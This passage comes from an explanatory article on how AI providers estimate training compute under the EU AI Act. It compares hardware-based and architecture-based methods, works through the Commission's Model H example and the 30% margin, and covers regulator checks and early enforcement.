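The number of chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate, so any mistake in F carries over unchanged. For the small model with long contexts in the previous section, leaving out attention makes the operation count 37% too low. The measured MFU and the total calculated from chip time would then also be 37% too low. The 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 has the same weakness, because DeepSeek's speed per chip also depends on its own operation count. That figure is higher than the 3.3 × 10^24 from the short formula at least partly because DeepSeek counted attention.

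The two methods are independent only if the utilisation figure does not come from the architecture-based estimate. An outsider's assumption, based on similar models, is independent but imprecise. Counters built into the chips are a more promising source. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a measure called Overall FLOP Utilization, which combines the share of time a chip's matrix units are active with the chip's clock speed. It requires no knowledge of the model and no changes to the training software. However, the counters include all the work the chip does, so a provider would still have to subtract recomputation and use the peak throughput for the number format used in training.

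### What chip time captures and what it misses

The method's main strength is that it works for any training technique, because searching through possible moves, writing thousands of answers and generating samples that are later discarded all take chip time. A provider doesn't need a separate formula for each activity, and the total already includes any discarded samples generated on its own training chips.

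Chip time also sets an upper limit on training compute without any estimate of utilisation, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. All of DeepSeek-V3's reported training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak, that would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. At the 8-bit peak, the limit is 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so chip-hours alone can't rule out that the model exceeded the threshold.

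The method also lets a company keep its design and the size of its data set confidential, and cloud providers may be able to confirm some of the hardware figures. This advantage is smaller if the utilisation is a measured MFU, because nobody can check an MFU without knowing the active parameters and the number of tokens.

The method's biggest weakness is that chip time doesn't show what the operations were for. A provider with good records can separate excluded work from the training that counts, but only if the jobs run at different times or on different chips. It could reserve separate chips for the work that counts, although moving data between the two groups of chips may slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding specific techniques from the legal definition, but the Commission excluded several.

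The hardware-based method omits computation done on other companies' chips. If a provider pays to generate private training data with another company's closed model, the Commission's definition includes that compute, but the provider sees only the text it receives. The architecture-based method doesn't solve this either, because the provider usually doesn't know how many active parameters the other company's model has.

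## Checking an estimate and defending it to a regulator

A provider with good records can estimate its training compute by both methods and compare the results. Researchers have done this for published models, and the two figures are usually fairly close.

### How closely the methods agree

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of a few models with both methods and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues later based their proposed 20% cut-off on 23 comparisons from Epoch's database. The ratio between the two estimates averaged 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one estimate on the other had an R² of 0.897 (an R² of 1 would mean that all the points lie exactly on a line).

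If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, so that none is below 1, then 23 ratios can have this average and standard deviation only if at least one is about 2.5 or higher. That exceeds the maximum factor of two that Erben and colleagues give elsewhere in the study, a figure they took from Epoch's earlier comparison. The high R² is weak evidence that the methods agree, because it also depends on how widely the models differ in size.

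Both comparisons cover only models whose developers disclosed enough for both calculations, and these models may not be typical. Two estimates can also agree when both are wrong. If a paper leaves out a training phase, neither estimate will include it. If the utilisation is a measured MFU, the two figures agree by construction.

Epoch AI labels the training compute estimates in its database "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90% sure that they are within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 of the true value, respectively. A hardware-based estimate for a language model can count as "confident" even if Epoch had to assume the utilisation. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative" because Epoch had only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Even a "confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP has a 90% range of 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider can seldom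 tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission expects more accuracy from providers, who can see their own records. They may use any method, as long as they judge, to the best of their ability, that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

With that 30% margin, a reported total between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true total on either side of the systemic-risk threshold, which the Act sets at 10^25 with no margin. For example, if a provider reports 7.7 × 10^24, the true total can be 30% higher, which is 10^25.

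Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, on notification, has no special rule for near misses, only the general duty to keep monitoring compute. However, the Commission says a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. Suppose the 30% margin is a 90% confidence interval around a normally distributed estimate. At a reported 8 × 10^24, the chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 is about 9%, while at 9.5 × 10^24 it is 39%. The Commission doesn't say what probability counts as "reasonably likely", but 39% would be hard to dismiss. A provider in that position should first try to narrow the uncertainty, for instance by measuring a utilisation figure it had only assumed. If the estimate is still that close to the threshold, asking the AI Office is safer than relying on the margin.

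If a provider wrongly fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, even if the Commission finds out much later. Accuracy also matters above the threshold, because the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 when the provider argues that the model is not among the most advanced.

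### A tenfold gap in the Commission's own example

One of the worked examples in the guidelines gives a very different answer under the other method. The Commission describes Model H as a language model with a billion parameters. According to its model card (the developer's published description), it took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission again assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

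The guidelines print this as 6.5 × 10^23, the highest total among their eight examples.

The Commission doesn't name the model, but the description fits the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, which lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. The identification is an inference, though a strong one. The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens, which is enough for the architecture-based method:

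6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. It would make Model H the lowest of the eight examples instead of the highest.

The assumed utilisation is the most obvious possible cause of the gap. The table shows how much of the gap the most likely corrections to each method would close. The third row uses the 58% that attention added to the hypothetical small model with long contexts, since Llama 3.2 1B also handles long texts.

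| Method | Assumption | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based | 50% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Hardware-based | 20% utilisation | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Architecture-based | attention adds 58% | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Architecture-based | short formula only | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

The short formula and the chip time agree only if the chips averaged 5% utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20% as the low end for language models, so something else probably took up chip time.

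Meta made the model by pruning a larger one, which means removing some of its parameters, and then used distillation, training the smaller model to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running the 70B model on one token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, 19 times as much as training the small model on that token. But the 370,000 hours shouldn't include the time for generating these outputs, because the card lists it separately, as 86,000 hours for the whole Llama 3.2 family.

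The family's 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 24% more chip time (460,000 hours). The gap would have been much larger if the chips had spent most of their time on each model's own arithmetic. If chip time rises linearly with parameter count, about 314,000 hours of each model's total went on something unrelated to model size. The remaining 56,000 hours for the 1B model would then correspond to a normal utilisation of 33%. This is only weak evidence, because a line can be drawn through any two points and the models may have trained on different numbers of tokens. If the chips were idle during the extra hours, the lower estimate is close to the truth, but if they were running larger models, the Commission's figure may be closer to the number of operations performed.

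For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. It doesn't say whether producing outputs for distillation qualifies, but Erben and colleagues would count it. At 50% utilisation, counting even half of the 86,000 hours would add 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP and lift the architecture-based estimate above 10^23.

Pruning raises a similar problem for the cumulative figure, which includes the compute used to train any existing model whose parameters the new one starts from. Meta's card doesn't name the model that was pruned. If that model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would add 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than either estimate for Model H.

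### Reporting both figures

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their average. The main text of their study recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the annex recommends the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum). For two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means are only about 1% apart, but the choice between them can still decide a close case. With estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, below it.

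Averaging also helps little when one of the estimates is badly wrong. For Model H, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, but neither shows where the chip time went. Comparing the two estimates is the useful part of the proposal, because a provider would have to explain a large gap. The Commission requires only one estimate, so a provider with one result on each side of a threshold could be tempted to report the lower one. It would then have to defend that choice as its best judgement.

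Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based figures, which suit a regulator because it can demand chip records and measured utilisation. Epoch AI prefers operation counts, which an outside researcher can often work out only from the parameters and tokens given in a paper. A provider has both kinds of information, but it needs an operation count for each phase anyway, so that count is the better basis for the reported total. Chip time is a good check that nothing large is missing.

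### What to keep on file

The Commission expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty of the result. Erben and colleagues point out that the Act also requires technical documentation of the compute, training time and energy consumption, whether or not a model carries systemic risk. They recommend that providers write out the formula for each training phase and link it to the records behind it, so that a regulator can repeat the calculation.

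Given the errors that can arise in each method, a useful file would contain at least:

- the active parameters, tokens and context lengths for each phase, including text that the provider generated and discarded
- the chip-hours for each phase, with the type of chip, the number format and the peak speed
- the source of each utilisation figure, and whether it includes recomputation
- a list of the runs that the provider left out, with the reason for each

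The provider should collect these records during training, because some, such as the number of rejected samples, are hard to reconstruct later.

### What a regulator can check

Comparing the two estimates is the easiest check, because the Commission can already request the necessary documents. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That test is loose enough to pass Model H, whose estimates differ by a factor of 9.9 and fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies the numbers for both calculations and can adjust them to match.

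Energy consumption could provide another estimate of chip time, but only if someone measured it. Meta bases its published emissions for Llama 3.2 on chip-hours and each chip's maximum power of 700 watts. For the 1B model, these give an energy consumption of 259 megawatt-hours before the data centre's overheads. Dividing this by 700 watts would only return the 370,000 hours that Meta reported. A meter reading would be independent of Meta's reported hours, but it would still not give the number of operations, because chips also draw power while they wait for data.

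Cloud companies know how many chips a developer rented, for how long and how they were connected. These records don't depend on the developer's word, but they give only an upper limit on training compute. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days could perform between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20–60% utilisation, but the developer may have used some of that time to serve users. A developer can also split its training between several cloud companies or use its own chips. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the legal basis for demanding the records is unclear. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance.

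A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). For many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve to models whose training compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute that would normally produce a given score. A model that scores much higher than its reported compute would predict deserves a closer look, but there are innocent explanations, such as better training data. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used only about 2% as much compute as its original training. Distillation can also make a small model look as if it had used more compute than it did.

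These checks can expose an implausible report, but none can prove one true. Employees may know things that are missing from the records, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology was not available when the JRC study came out in 2025.

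### Does precision matter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that measurement details are not critical while the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error corresponds to little more than two months of growth. Sara Hooker objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that policies set thresholds but don't specify how to measure compute for modern designs, or for models that store their parameters in shorter number formats.

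In the JRC study, which Heim also co-wrote, Erben and colleagues accept that Hooker's concern is valid. They reply that hardware-based estimates stay reliable whatever the design or number format, and that standard rules can handle the difficult cases in the architecture-based method. Their claim about hardware-based estimates is too optimistic. For DeepSeek-V3, combining the 8-bit peak with a typical utilisation figure doubled the estimate, and for Model H an assumed utilisation may have produced an error of up to a factor of ten.

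Heim and Koessler's argument works for the largest developers, whose new models soon far exceed a fixed threshold. It is less convincing for the companies that follow them, whose models are more likely to be close to 10^25. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that, under aggressive projections, hundreds of models would pass that threshold by 2026. As more models come near it, more classifications will depend on measurement details. The Commission's guidelines, which appeared a year after Hooker's paper, settle some of these details, such as number formats and recomputation, but give no formula for mixture-of-experts models.

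### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview that the Commission was asking how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

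Euractiv doesn't list training compute among the topics of the requests, and there is no clear public evidence that they covered it. Later enforcement has also focused on other matters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Compute may still come up indirectly. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which normally requires a compute estimate. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and failing to answer that can lead to a fine.
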